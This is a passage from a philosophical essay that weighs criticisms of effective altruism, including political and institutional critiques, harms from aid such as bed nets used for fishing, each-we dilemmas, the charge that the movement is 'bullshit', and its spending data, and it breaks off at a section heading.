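None of this shows that the goal of doing the most good is incoherent. DiGiovanni assumes that some outcomes are better than others, and argues that we can't tell which actions lead to them. Someone can coherently want to open a safe without having any clue about the combination. But effective altruism is also a project of acting on judgments about which actions do the most good. If we can never make those judgments, people can sincerely try to do the most good and still have no better reason to buy bed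 nets than to burn the money.

*Should you go with your best guess?*, an earlier essay by DiGiovanni, suggests that the problem may be the vast scope of the goal rather than the maximality rule. A donor could choose a smaller goal, such as helping people as much as possible in ways that evidence can show. By that standard, nets are clearly better than wishes. But the donor then gives up the claim that nets are better all things considered, along with much of the case for projects whose value lies almost entirely in the distant future.

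People who disagree with the argument also have to decide where it goes wrong, because, as DiGiovanni points out, their answer affects what they should do. Those who think it is enough to weigh the effects they understand will tend to favour present needs. Those who think we should make a best guess about everything have to include as many strange and remote considerations as possible. Many effective altruists do neither consistently. They leave out long-run effects when they recommend bed nets but rely on them when they recommend preventing extinction.

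Critics of effective altruism face a version of the same problem. Tremlett quotes one of the competition's judges as saying that any plausible moral view requires some limited concern for consequences, since we should save two drowning children rather than one if all else is equal. But we never know that all else is equal, as Kühberger's rescue in the Danube shows. Anyone who still thinks we should save the two needs a reason that holds even though we don't know what the children will grow up to do, and a donor could use any such reason too.

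## Political change and the side effects of aid

Critics say that effective altruists give too little attention to politics and to the damage that aid can do. Some effects of a donation are fairly easy to foresee. A donor who buys bed nets can't spend the same money on a campaign to change a law, and a charity that opens an office in a poor country will hire local nurses and deal with local officials.

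### The institutional critique

In the most developed version of the political objection, known as the institutional critique, critics blame the way effective altruists measure results. Researchers can compare villages that received bed nets with villages that did not, but they cannot compare a country that reformed its land law with the same country in the same years without the reform. Evaluators who look for evidence like that from the villages will tend to choose small benefits they can prove over political change. Critics call this measurability bias. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, Crary also reports the charge that this bias is politically dangerous because it hides the political causes of misery and weakens the movements that might remove those causes.

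In a 2015 essay that Chappell quotes, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan asked what the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would be, and how anyone could calculate it for a society unlike any that exists. Iason Gabriel and Brian McElwee later described a "missing middle" in what effective altruists support, between safe projects with modest benefits, such as bed nets, and very uncertain ones with enormous possible benefits, such as preventing human extinction. Political campaigns against poverty often fall in this middle, with fairly large benefits and a fair chance of success.

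The critique also comes from outside the left. A commenter on *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection* distinguishes its socialist form from that of the economist Lant Pritchett, which the commenter calls neoliberal. Schliesser notes that South Korea went from great poverty to wealth within a generation, and doubts that foreign charity had much to do with it. If Schliesser is right, a donor who could slightly improve a poor country's economic policy might do more good than one who buys malaria nets.

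Crary's main example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities much as GiveWell rates charities that help people. Nine organisations received one of its two highest ratings for 2019, and at least eight of them worked on farmed animals. Six of the eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The other two, the Good Food Institute and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, aimed more at changing the food system. The evaluator said it was more confident in its assessments of short-term welfare reforms than in its assessments of long-term efforts to change the system. Crary thinks such ratings leave the meat industry's place in the economy unquestioned. She says they also undervalue animal sanctuaries, activists in the Global South who resist the spread of factory farms, and vegan groups that work through churches and local markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods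 in the United States.

Lower confidence can be a good reason for a lower rating. Suppose that $1 million could either keep a million hens out of cages for a year or pay for a campaign against new factory farms, which has a 2 per cent chance of keeping 100 million hens out of cages for a year. On these figures, the campaign does twice as much good on average, and an evaluator who gives it no credit because no study can confirm the 2 per cent chance is biased. But if that figure comes from the campaigners, and similar campaigns have succeeded once in 500 attempts, the evaluator should cut the estimate to about 200,000 hens and prefer the first option.

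The 2019 ratings are consistent with either explanation, and Crary does not show which is correct. Her own fear that welfare reforms may help industrial farming survive is also a long-term prediction. She concedes that the reforms can reduce many animals' pain and might even hasten the industry's end.

### Whether the evidence favours politics

Chappell answers the critique with a dilemma. If a critic's evidence, taken as a whole, shows that working for political change is a better bet than the safer alternatives, effective altruists should work for political change. If it does not, the critic has no grounds for saying that they should. Someone who believes that civil rights campaigns greatly improved society can use that history to estimate what a similar campaign would achieve now. Effective altruists already make rough guesses about the harm of human extinction, and Chappell sees no reason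 why people could not also estimate the harm of racism.

History supports the claim that impartial concern for welfare leaves room for politics. Schliesser notes that Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian followers campaigned for education, free trade and representative government in the nineteenth century.

The dilemma works less well as a defence of what effective altruists do. People can hold the right principle and still misjudge the evidence, particularly if they have spent years learning to trust experiments. Chappell says anyone trying to do the most good has to correct a harmful bias once they recognise it, but people are often slow to recognise their own. Gabriel and McElwee's complaint is about this kind of misjudgement, and settling it would require comparing particular political campaigns with particular grants.

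In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (*Social Philosophy and Policy*, 2025), Freiman argues that most people should spend none of their charitable time on politics. He imagines hundreds of children drowning in a huge lake. Volunteers are building a fence around it, and you can join them or work as a lifeguard. Your help would not affect whether the fence succeeds, but as a lifeguard you would save several children. Freiman thinks you should spend all your volunteering time as a lifeguard, even though the fence addresses the cause of the drownings. Similarly, he thinks a heart surgeon who operates for free should not take time off to study the candidates and vote if a patient would die as a result.

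The philosopher Brian Leiter suggested that if all of Singer's followers put their money and effort into radical reform, they would do more good than through charity. Freiman grants this for the sake of argument but denies that it determines what any one of them should do, because one more recruit to a revolution achieves nothing if too few people join and isn't needed if enough do. He quotes the philosopher Brian Berkey, who agrees that effective altruists should take collective action seriously but thinks they often can't count on enough others to join.

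Freiman's lake case settles less than it seems to, because he stipulates that your work on the fence will make no difference, which volunteers seldom know. Suppose the fence would save 5,000 children and there is a one-in-500 chance that it would fail without you. You would then save 10 children on average by building, compared with perhaps three as a lifeguard. Freiman accepts that effective altruists should choose politics when it does the most good, so the disagreement is about how often that happens. Voting in a safe seat is unlikely to do the most good, while giving $1 million to the only group drafting a ban on lead paint in a small country is much more likely to.

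Freiman also says that GiveWell will save more than 200,000 lives with $2 billion in donations, and that anyone who prefers anti-capitalist activism should show that it would have done more with the same money. This is a reasonable request. But his own examples of reforms that would help future generations are replacing Social Security, the American state pension, with genuine retirement saving, and leaving drug prices uncontrolled. Leiter would presumably oppose both. Critics who agree that effective altruists neglect politics may therefore disagree about every law they want to change.

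### What a detached observer can miss

Crary also responds to the dilemma by arguing that effective altruists are in no position to judge the evidence about politics. She objects to detached judgement in the study of social life as well as in morality, and argues that a just understanding of an unjust society depends on appreciating what its marginalised members suffer. Crary (2024) later says that effective altruists lack the resources to dismiss justice movements as ineffective.

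She is right that measurements can miss a wrong. An inspector who timed the buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 would have found that passengers in the back arrived at the same moment as those in the front. To see what was wrong, the inspector would have had to understand what it meant to make Black passengers sit in the back.

But people who understood this still compared strategies by their likely results. In March 1955 the Montgomery police arrested Claudette Colvin, a 15-year-old who had refused to give up her seat. Local Black leaders decided not to build a campaign around her, partly because they doubted that a teenager would win enough public support. Nine months later they organised a boycott around Rosa Parks. They used their knowledge of Montgomery to judge which case would do more to end segregation.

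Crary's argument is therefore better as advice about who should evaluate political movements than as a proof that nobody can compare them. She makes such comparisons herself when she says that only campaigners who understand the economic forces behind factory farms have a chance of being "more than accidentally effective".

### Who defines the problem

In *Effective altruism in global health*, Celie, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) accept that effectiveness matters when resources are scarce. But they argue that effective altruism may leave the communities it is meant to help without a say in how experts produce knowledge about them, an objection they call the epistemic critique.

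*Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (2026) gives an example of how concentrated that power can be. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, which estimates how much harm each disease does, began in 2007 with $105 million from the Gates Foundation and received another $279 million in 2017. The foundation also uses evidence measured in DALYs, or years of healthy life lost, to choose and evaluate its own grants. It therefore funds the measurements it relies on to direct billions of dollars. The paper calls for independent institutions under democratic control, though it does not object to rigorous measurement.

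The choice of measure can change what donors fund. If a stillbirth counts as no loss, as it did in one version of the Global Burden of Disease study, a programme for safer births will look less valuable than it would if bereaved parents had chosen the weights. Recipients' views already partly influence GiveWell's moral weights, but GiveWell decides how much. Cash transfers give recipients more control because each family decides which problem to address, but a family can't use the money to vaccinate the rest of its district.

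Consulting a whole community is also difficult. Wenar (2010) observes in *Poverty is No Pond* that village elders, who are often the most conservative people in the village, gain power when charities work with them. If a charity asks the elders what the village needs, they may say little about what its girls need. The epistemic critique is a good reason to consult recipients and to publish the weights so that others can change them. It offers less guidance when recipients disagree or cannot be consulted, as with infants and hens.

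### Harm done by aid

Wenar mainly objects that donors hear about the people aid helps but not about those it harms. Food aid can lower the prices that local farmers receive, and charities sometimes have to pay corrupt officials or warlords to operate. A World Bank project in Kenya paid its staff 12 to 24 times what a senior economist in the Kenyan government earned, which gave skilled people a strong reason to leave public service. A government may also do less for its poorest citizens if it expects foreigners to look after them. Wenar takes no position on whether aid does more harm than good overall. He concludes that some aid probably makes some people worse off, even when it helps on balance, and that donors can't reliably estimate its total effects.

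Wenar tested this on GiveWell's recommendation of PSI, a charity that sold subsidised bed nets. GiveWell had estimated that PSI saved a life for about $820, based on the number of nets, the budget, the chance that people would use a net and the chance that a net in use would save someone. The estimate left out anyone the programme might harm and the possibility that another agency would have supplied the nets anyway. He thinks donors are less like a passer-by at a pond than like someone who pays strangers to rescue children from a lake, when the strangers must push through a crowd on a pier without railings to reach the water.

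Wenar says that Singer's principle ignores the risk of harming others, though he acknowledges in a footnote that the original wording covers it. Singer's exception for sacrifices included "causing anything else comparably bad to happen". Singer's later discussion of the principle omits the risk, as do the figures that charities give to donors.

It is harder to decide when donors may accept such harm. Suppose a programme saves 100 children but causes two other deaths as a side effect. People accept ambulances, which occasionally hit pedestrians, because everyone in the city is safer with them. The same defence works for aid when the people at risk are also likely to benefit, but not when a charity's payments help a warlord terrorise a region the charity never reaches.

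The philosopher Larry Temkin helped launch two university chapters of Giving What We Can but has since become less sure how people should help. His book *Being Good in a World of Need* discusses the economist Angus Deaton's view that aid groups and donors may do more harm than good in the poorest countries. Deaton compared how much aid countries received with how well they developed and found no sign of an overall benefit. He suggests that a government that depends on taxes has to listen to its citizens, while one that depends on foreign aid can ignore them and blame the charities when things go wrong.

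Deaton's comparison is weak evidence by itself, because donors send aid to countries in trouble, just as hospitals admit people who are ill. His explanation is also more plausible for large grants to governments than for bed nets, which give a ruler little to spend. Temkin still has a good point about staff, because hiring an excellent nurse means losing whatever she would have done in her old job, and charities seldom report that loss.

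#### Bed nets used for fishing

One side effect specific enough to estimate is that people sometimes use bed nets to fish, and the fine mesh traps young fish as well as adults. *Using mosquito nets for fishing potential threat to both humans and nature* (Dunning, 2018) reports on the first global assessment of the practice, which warned that it could damage the fish stocks that poor communities depend on for food.

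A *New York Times* article about the problem had already prompted GiveWell's *Putting the problem of bed nets used for fishing in perspective* (2015). In April 2024, GiveWell commissioned Rethink Priorities to look into overfishing. GiveWell (2025) then estimated the effects of a campaign covering a million people. Each unit in the table is a benefit or harm equivalent to saving or losing the life of one child under five.

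| | Typical area | "Hot spot" |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the nets | 882 | 529 |
| Harm from fishing with them | 2 | 182 |
| Net benefit | 880 | 347 |

In a typical area, fishing with bed nets cancels less than 1 per cent of the benefit. In a hot spot, where nearly every household fishes with the nets and people were already catching too many fish, the campaign does about 60 per cent less good than elsewhere. Most of that loss is because families stop sleeping under the nets sooner, not because there are fewer fish. GiveWell thinks hot spots account for fewer than one in 200 distributions.

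These estimates come from GiveWell, which recommends the nets, and they depend on nine surveys that are probably unrepresentative and on a crude model of fish stocks. In one survey on Lake Tanganyika, more than 80 per cent of households had fished with bed nets at some point, and GiveWell accepts that a campaign could do more harm than good where such fishing is common. But in a typical area the harm would have to be over 400 times as large as estimated to cancel the benefit, and the evidence that nets save lives comes from a review of 23 randomised trials. Most people who lose fish probably also receive nets, so the defence of ambulances applies to them too.

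Wenar's charge was therefore fair when he made it, but GiveWell has now largely answered it for this harm. A fish stock is much easier to model than a government's willingness to look after its citizens. An evaluator who counted the lost fish but ignored the weakened government would repeat measurability bias when assessing aid's harms.

### Doing worse together

Temkin also worries about what he calls an each-we dilemma, in which each person does the most good they can individually, but together they produce a worse outcome than they could have. In his example, Uhuru passes a reservoir where a child is drowning. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer brain damage. If she dives in with it on, its battery will slightly pollute the drinking water of a million people. In *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, Clark and Pummer suppose that the brain damage is a burden of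 10,000 units and the pollution is a burden of 1 unit for each person who drinks the water.

Temkin thinks it is generally better to spread a large burden thinly over many people than to impose a smaller total burden on a few who would suffer badly. On this principle, Uhuru produces the better outcome by keeping her watch on. But the principle runs into problems when 30,000 rescuers at the same reservoir face the same choice.

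| | Burden on the children | Burden on people who drink the water |
|---|---|---|
| One rescuer keeps the watch on | None | 1 each for a million people |
| One rescuer takes it off | 10,000 for one child | None |
| All 30,000 keep their watches on | None | 30,000 each for a million people |
| All 30,000 take them off | 10,000 each for 30,000 children | None |

If they all keep their watches on, each of a million people suffers three times as much as a brain-damaged child would have. Aid could have a similar result if each charity helps a few people greatly but slightly weakens a government on which millions depend.

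Clark and Pummer reply that Temkin's principle conflicts with impartiality as MacAskill defines it. They compare two outcomes for the same ten people:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 9 | 10 |
| Outcome B | 3 | 4 | 5 | … | 11 | 2 |

The tenth person would lose 8 units if B were chosen, while each of the others would lose only 2 if A were chosen, so Temkin's principle favours A. But the levels in A run from 1 to 10 and those in B from 2 to 11. On MacAskill's definition it makes no difference who has which level, so B is better. The same conflict arises with a thousand people arranged in the same way, where choosing B would mean a loss of 998 units for the last person and a gain of only 2 for each of the others.

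They also argue that Temkin's kind of dilemma is impossible if each outcome has a fixed degree of goodness that doesn't depend on the alternatives. If a group produces the best outcome it can, no member could have improved on it by acting differently. So there is always some combination of actions in which each member does the most good individually and the group could not do better. Temkin has argued against the assumption for years, but an effective altruist who accepts it need not worry about the reservoir. Someone who only adds up the burdens would tell even a single rescuer to take off the watch, since a million units is more than 10,000.

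Clark and Pummer agree that more ordinary each-we dilemmas occur. Suppose a clinic has five nurses and will close if it loses two or more, which would do 100 units of harm. Five charities each hire one nurse, who does 10 units of good in her new job. Each charity can correctly say that the clinic would have closed anyway, so its own hiring added 10 units of good. Together they have done 50 units of good and 100 of harm. If they had agreed to hire only one nurse between them, they would have done 10 units of good and the clinic would still be open. A health ministry could enforce such a limit, unless aid has already weakened the ministry, as Deaton fears.

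Alexander Dietz raises a similar problem about donations to political causes. Two donors can each lift one person out of poverty by giving to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, or they can jointly fund a campaign that would relax immigration rules and help millions. The campaign will fail unless both give, so neither should support it alone. Dietz suggests that donors think of themselves as a team. Freiman answers that this helps only if each donor can expect the other to take part.

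Freiman's solution is a contract in which donors each pledge $5,000 to the campaign, which receives the money only if pledges reach $10 million. Otherwise the donors get their money back with a $200 bonus, so even someone who expects the campaign to fall short has a reason to pledge. If 1,999 people pledged, one short of the target, the organisers would owe almost $400,000 in bonuses. The contract is also best suited to projects with a known price, and people who campaign to change immigration law rarely know in advance that $10 million will be enough.

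## The charge that effective altruism is bullshit

Crary and Wenar treat effective altruism as a serious but mistaken view. Other critics doubt that it is a serious view, and some call it "bullshit". Philosophers have given that word some fairly exact meanings, so we can test the charge.

In a 1986 essay, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech made without concern for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. A politician who praises a town's proud history without having looked it up is bullshitting, even if the town turns out to have one. The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen answered in 2002 that sincere people can produce bullshit too. He had in mind some French Marxist philosophy that he had studied earnestly when he was young. Cohen thought a statement was bullshit if nobody could make it clear without turning it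 into a different statement. One test he discussed is to put "not" into the sentence and see whether it becomes less plausible. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) adds true but misleading statements, which Frankfurt's definition misses, such as a graph that presents accurate data deceptively.

People apply the word to effective altruism casually, but nobody seems to have published a developed argument under that name. Four charges come close.

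| Charge | What would have to be true | What it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Emptiness | Everyone who tries to do good already accepts the idea | The ideas |
| Unclarity | Nobody can explain "the most good" well enough for a claim about it to be false | The ideas |
| False precision | Effective altruists would do the same things whatever their numbers were | People who use numbers in this way |
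| Self-service | The money mainly benefits effective altruists | People who spend it in this way |

### Banal or objectionable

In *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, the American writer Freddie deBoer argues that whatever is commendable about effective altruism is not particular to it, and "that which is particular to EA isn't commendable". The Centre for Effective Altruism says it identifies the world's most pressing problems and the best solutions to them, and uses the findings to do good. DeBoer thinks no one could argue with that, but since everyone who gives sincerely wants to do good well, he thinks it is no more a philosophy than "do politics good" is a political platform. When he looks for something more specific, he finds debates about whether termites are sentient, a proposal to drive predators extinct for the sake of their prey, and a fixation on apocalyptic artificial intelligence.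 He compares this to a shell game, the street trick in which the pea is never under the cup you pick.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, replies that it is easy to define effective altruism in a way that excludes most people. His definition has three steps: giving a fixed proportion of your income or working for a charity, thinking as hard about which causes matter most as a fund manager thinks about stocks, and actually doing both. He guesses that fewer than a tenth of people take the first step, and that fewer than a tenth of those take the second. Of the people who would endorse both steps in principle, he thinks fewer than a tenth carry them out.

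These are guesses, mostly about how people behave. But there is also evidence that many people reject the idea itself. About half of the people Pummer asked thought that someone who is permitted to keep their money is also permitted to give it to any charity they choose, which the conditional duty denies. An early primer by Alexander describes eleven thousand British donors who gave £550,000 to keep the painting *The Blue Rigi* in a British museum, when they could have paid for better sanitation in African villages. They may have sincerely wanted to do good without wanting to do as much good as possible.

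The economist John Quiggin (2023) argues in *In defence of effective altruism* that most research on welfare policy and development aid takes effective altruism's central premise for granted. He states this premise as giving poor people what they most need, which is usually money. One commenter pointed out that effective altruists believe something more contentious. By their standards, a donor who gives poor Australians exactly what they need almost certainly falls short, because the same money would do more in a much poorer country. Effective altruism therefore includes a view about whom to help, which Quiggin's premise leaves out.

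Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, makes the related complaint that the idea is old: development economists were testing anti-poverty programmes with randomised trials before the movement existed. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee helped found a research centre for this at MIT in 2003, and they shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics with Michael Kremer. Scharpf is right about the history, and early evaluators in the movement relied heavily on such trials. But an idea that economists spent decades developing is not empty. Crary also undermines the charge of emptiness when she says that effective altruists' notions of "reason" and "evidence" belong to a highly technical programme and are not common sense.

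DeBoer's claim that the distinctive parts of effective altruism are bad partly depends on how he sorts them. Alexander observes that if you take away everything in a movement that everyone accepts, you will be left with things that many people dislike. Nearly everyone wants clean rivers, so a critic who ignores that goal could judge environmentalists entirely on their most disputed demands. Hoffman argues in *Effective Altruism is not a no-brainer* that someone would probably have already funded any intervention that was obviously good and cheap, so the neglected ones will tend to seem odd because they are hard to explain or offend people's intuitions. Most odd ideas are neglected because they are bad, but *Freddie deBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism* cites a good one, the tens of millions of dollars that effective altruists gave to pandemic preparedness years before COVID-19.

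DeBoer also asks why people shouldn't fund malaria nets without the philosophy. Alexander answers that many alcoholics want to stop drinking but only some join Alcoholics Anonymous. He doubts he would give much if he hadn't taken the 10 per cent pledge, and admits that he still looks for excuses at the end of the year. That is one person's experience, and the effect on others is hard to measure. According to Alexander's *Contra Stone On EA*, Lyman Stone found that people in San Francisco and Boston, where Google searches for effective altruism are most common, give only slightly more to charity than people elsewhere. This test is too insensitive to show much, because if 5,000 effective altruists in a region of five million people each gave an extra $10,000 a year, average giving would rise by only $10 per person.

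Critics are right that effective altruism's slogans are empty, since nobody opposes doing good well. But effective altruism also holds that a donor should choose whichever cause helps most, counting strangers equally. That idea is not empty, because many thoughtful people reject it, including several of effective altruism's critics.

### Retreating to a weaker claim

Another commenter on Quiggin's post called effective altruism a motte-and-bailey, a term Alexander did much to popularise. It comes from a type of medieval castle whose occupants lived in a courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a tower on a mound (the motte) when attacked. Someone arguing this way makes a bold claim, retreats to a safe one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one. For effective altruism, the bold claim might be that work on AI should come before feeding the poor, and the safe one that charities shouldn't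 waste money.

Alexander's *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, which answers an earlier remark by deBoer, defends this kind of retreat. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is nonsense can still give to animal charities. If they also reject animal welfare, they can give a tenth of their income to people in poor countries. If they think a tenth is too much, or would rather help people nearer home, they can still give something, in a planned way, to poor people in their own country. Alexander compares these claims to the floors of a tower, in which the lower floors still stand if the top one is demolished.

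He is right that rejecting the claims about AI is not a reason to give nothing. Falling back on the general case for giving is legitimate as long as the person who does so really stops relying on the claims about AI. Suppose a fundraiser asks Mei for £1,000 for an AI safety group, and she says she doubts that such groups achieve anything. If he replies that she should buy bed nets instead, he has done nothing wrong. But if he tells her how many lives bed nets save and then asks again for the £1,000 for the AI group, he is using the evidence for one cause to raise money for another.

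Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023) defends the movement by its achievements, including the lives it has saved. One commenter, Eli Lifland, agreed that these achievements were very good but denied that they showed the movement to be good for the world overall. Surveys suggest that most of its leaders think long-term risks matter more than anything else, so by their own standards the movement's overall effect depends mainly on whether they have reduced or increased those risks. Alexander later admitted a mistake, which answered part of the criticism.

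The lowest floor of the tower also lies outside effective altruism as MacAskill defines it. A person who gives a planned sum to poor people at home may reject both impartiality and maximising. If defenders retreat to that floor, deBoer can fairly say they are defending ordinary charity, even if few people practise it as carefully as they should.

Alexander often answers critics by asking whether they give away a tenth of their income. It is a good question for anyone to ask themselves, but a critic who gives nothing may still be right. Alexander seems to know this. In an imaginary dialogue, his critic accuses him of confusing a flawed community with altruism itself to deflect all criticism. Alexander replies "You caught me" and asks again about the 10 per cent.

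### Whether "the most good" is clear

DeBoer's other objection to the goal is that people can't agree on how to do the most good while they disagree about what the most good is. But people who disagree about an answer usually understand the question. Doctors may disagree about whether a longer life with pain is healthier than a shorter one without it, but they still understand "health" well enough to tell that cholera is bad for it.

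Cohen's account provides a better test. We can clarify the claim that bed nets do more good than guide dogs by saying that a given sum raises people's welfare more, counting everyone equally, when spent on nets rather than guide dogs. This is recognisably the same claim, and it could be false if, say, mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide or families didn't use the nets. Adding "not" to the sentence also makes it much less plausible, so the claim passes both of Cohen's tests.

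"Preventing extinction does more good than bed nets" is less clear, because its meaning depends on whether the speaker holds the total view or a person-affecting view. If the speaker doesn't say which, listeners don't have enough to assess the claim, and many would find its opposite just as plausible. But the speaker can clarify the claim by naming the view, so it is not bullshit in Cohen's sense. A speaker who keeps switching between the two views may still be bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

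The charge comes closest to succeeding in comparisons between species. In the two-envelopes problem, the answer reversed when the donor changed the unit from humans to hens. If nothing about the donor's beliefs favours one unit, "this helps more" has no definite meaning until the donor picks one. Foot's and Crary's objection to ranking all good acts on one scale also limits what the phrase can mean, but donors can still compare how much two charities help people.

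DeBoer also quotes Lenman's argument that we have no idea which actions do the most good in the very long run. The argument does not support the charge of unclarity, because a claim has to mean something before we can be clueless about whether it is true. And if deBoer is right that everyone who tries to act morally shares effective altruists' goal, Lenman's argument is as much a problem for all of them as for effective altruists.

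"The most good" is therefore clear enough that people can be wrong about it in most choices between charities that help people, but it is sometimes too unclear in choices between people and animals. When it is too unclear, effective altruists have a reason to stop claiming an answer. They can still follow the weaker rule of avoiding any option that is worse than another on every reasonable weighting.

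### Numbers as evidence and as decoration

Leiter (2024), in *Philosopher Leif Wenar on effective (i.e., short-term, measurable) altruism*, called Wenar's *Wired* essay "basically right" and added that even the emphasis on short-term, measurable effects involves bad measurements. In the passage Leiter quotes, Wenar calls MacAskill "shameless" and mentions MacAskill's chapter "How You Can Save Hundreds of Lives".

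The title is an example of a claim that may be true but misleads. At GiveWell's current estimate of $5,500 per life saved with bed nets, saving 200 people would cost $1.1 million. To give that much by donating a tenth of their income for forty years, someone would have to earn $275,000 a year. Dana, who earns $50,000, would save about 36 people, which is remarkable but well short of hundreds.

*On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique of Effective Altruism* replies that even if everything in Wenar's essay were true, it would show only that some of the movement's charities have flaws. This is a reasonable defence of the idea of effective altruism, but it is less helpful to a donor who chose a charity because of its numbers and needs them to be roughly right.

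On Frankfurt's account, an inaccurate number is not bullshit if the person who uses it cares whether it is accurate. A practical test is whether a different number, or new evidence, would change what they do. GiveWell has passed this test several times. In 2017 it recommended No Lean Season, a programme run by the charity Evidence Action that lent poor families in rural Bangladesh money to travel for work in the hungry months before the harvest. An earlier trial had found that this kind of help led more people to travel and enabled their families to eat better, but a trial of a larger version found that it had not increased travel or family incomes. In November 2018 GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed that the programme should no longer be a top charity, and Evidence Action closed it in 2019.

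GiveWell has also changed its numbers because of outside criticism. In its case for treating children for intestinal worms, it assumed that the treatment would raise their incomes as adults by a constant amount. In 2022 researchers at the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that the gains in the main study seemed to shrink over time. GiveWell accepted that it had not justified its assumption, said correcting it might lower its estimates by 10 to 30 per cent, and paid the critics a prize. The same year it removed deworming programmes from its list of top charities under a new rule that required more certainty. The institute has also nearly halved its own estimate for group therapy, the intervention it had promoted most.

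All of these cases concern programmes that researchers can observe. Estimates of how much a project reduces the risk of extinction are much harder to correct. If someone calculates that $1 million lowers the risk by one in 100 million, and the true figure is a thousand times smaller, nothing in the next ten years is likely to reveal the mistake. Someone can still make such an estimate honestly, to show their assumptions and test how sensitive their conclusion is to them. The estimate is only for show if they had already decided to fund the project and chose a probability large enough to justify it.

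Too many digits can mislead even when the researchers are careful. A reader who remembers Rethink Priorities' figure of 0.332 for chickens but forgets the enormous uncertainty around it will think the researchers know far more than they claim to.

False precision is therefore a fair complaint against some books, fundraisers and speculative calculations, but not against GiveWell's main work. It also isn't an objection to the idea of doing the most good, which doesn't require anyone to use a precise number when they have only a rough range.

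### Where the money goes

The last charge is that effective altruism mostly serves effective altruists and their donors. After FTX collapsed, the economist and legal scholar Neil Buchanan wrote in *The Effective Altruism Fig Leaf Never Truly Covered the Shame Underneath* (2022) that a clever young person who wants a comfortable life can always get one by telling rich people what they want to hear, which is that they are admirable and should keep making money as they have been.

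In September 2022, before Samuel Bankman-Fried's downfall, a writer using the name Sven Rone warned that relying on very rich donors such as Bankman-Fried could conflict with the movement's stated mission (quoted in Carmichael, 2023, *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*).

*Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) adds examples of luxury, including a manor house in Oxfordshire that the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent organisation bought for $18.5 million, and a party for MacAskill's 2022 book at a restaurant where the tasting menu cost $438 a head. Torres also reports, citing a source at a publicity firm, that MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote the book. DeBoer treats the $10 million as money spent, but a budget limit doesn't show how much was spent.

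Defenders can say, perhaps correctly, that the house was an investment its owners could resell and that a successful book may attract more in donations than it costs. But people can justify almost any expense by saying it will bring in recruits, so they should estimate the benefit beforehand and check it afterwards. Otherwise, the calculation is decoration in the sense described above.

DeBoer objects that $10 million could have bought a lot of mosquito nets. He is right. At GiveWell's figures, it would pay for more than a million and a half nets or save about 1,800 children. But DeBoer is judging MacAskill's conduct by the standard MacAskill himself recommends, so his objection depends on the idea that people should compare what they spend with the good the same money could do elsewhere.

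Other effective altruists live very differently. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* describes a Boston couple who pledged to give away half their income every year and said they had spent only $15,000 in a year when they earned $245,000. Neither the couple nor the manor house shows what is typical, so spending data are more useful.

#### The spending data

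In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis accepts that charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation are better than many alternatives. Davis's main objection is that the movement gives its founding principles much lower priority than "building a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. Davis bases this on the grants of about $840 million that Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, made in 2025. The table compares these grants with the split that members preferred in Pedersen and Moss's 2024 survey.

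| | Members' preferred share | Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Present-day people | 37% | $150 million (18%) |
| Long-term future | 35% | $490 million (58%) |
| Everything else, including animals | 28% | $200 million (24%) |

The categories don't match exactly, but the funder clearly gave more weight to the long term than ordinary members would have. But GiveWell directed $427 million over almost the same twelve months, mostly to health programmes in poor countries. The two funders' totals may overlap, because Coefficient Giving also supports some of GiveWell's choices. Together they gave between $427 million and $577 million to present-day people, about as much as Coefficient Giving gave to long-term causes. A critic could reply that many of GiveWell's donors are not effective altruists, and including other funders would change the totals again.

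Even a correct total for each cause would not show who benefits. Most of a hospital's budget may go to doctors, who are comfortably off, but patients still benefit from their work. So Davis needs to show that the long-term grants do little for anyone except the people who receive them. Davis argues that nobody has a convincing plan for making AI safe, and that the problem is no longer neglected, given that the AI company Anthropic went public at a value of about $1.5 trillion.

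The second argument is weak. A company's value reflects the profits investors expect, not how much anyone spends on safety, and Davis also thinks that building more capable AI works against safety. If that is right, the investment in Anthropic makes independent safety work more neglected by comparison. The first argument is a reason to expect many grants to fail, but researchers often begin without a convincing plan. Davis's better argument is that several kinds of safety research have mainly made AI more capable. If so, the funders may have made the problem worse, which would be a serious mistake, but one people can make without being selfish.

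Suspicion is still reasonable when members of a movement conclude that the most important work in the world is work they enjoy and their friends will fund. Outsiders could test that suspicion by checking how many grants go to people with no previous connection to the movement, and whether funders stop supporting projects that achieve nothing. Davis's totals show neither.

Rone's warning also applies to the movement's newest source of money. Scharpf reports that Anthropic's co-founders, who became billionaires when the company went public on 19 November 2026, have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Torres regards Anthropic as basically an effective altruist organisation, although neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. If much of this money goes to effective altruist groups, they will have a financial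 reason to judge Anthropic kindly.

Some of the movement's spending is therefore self-serving, but the charge is unproven for the movement as a whole. Even if every member were self-serving, helping strangers as much as possible would be just as important.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

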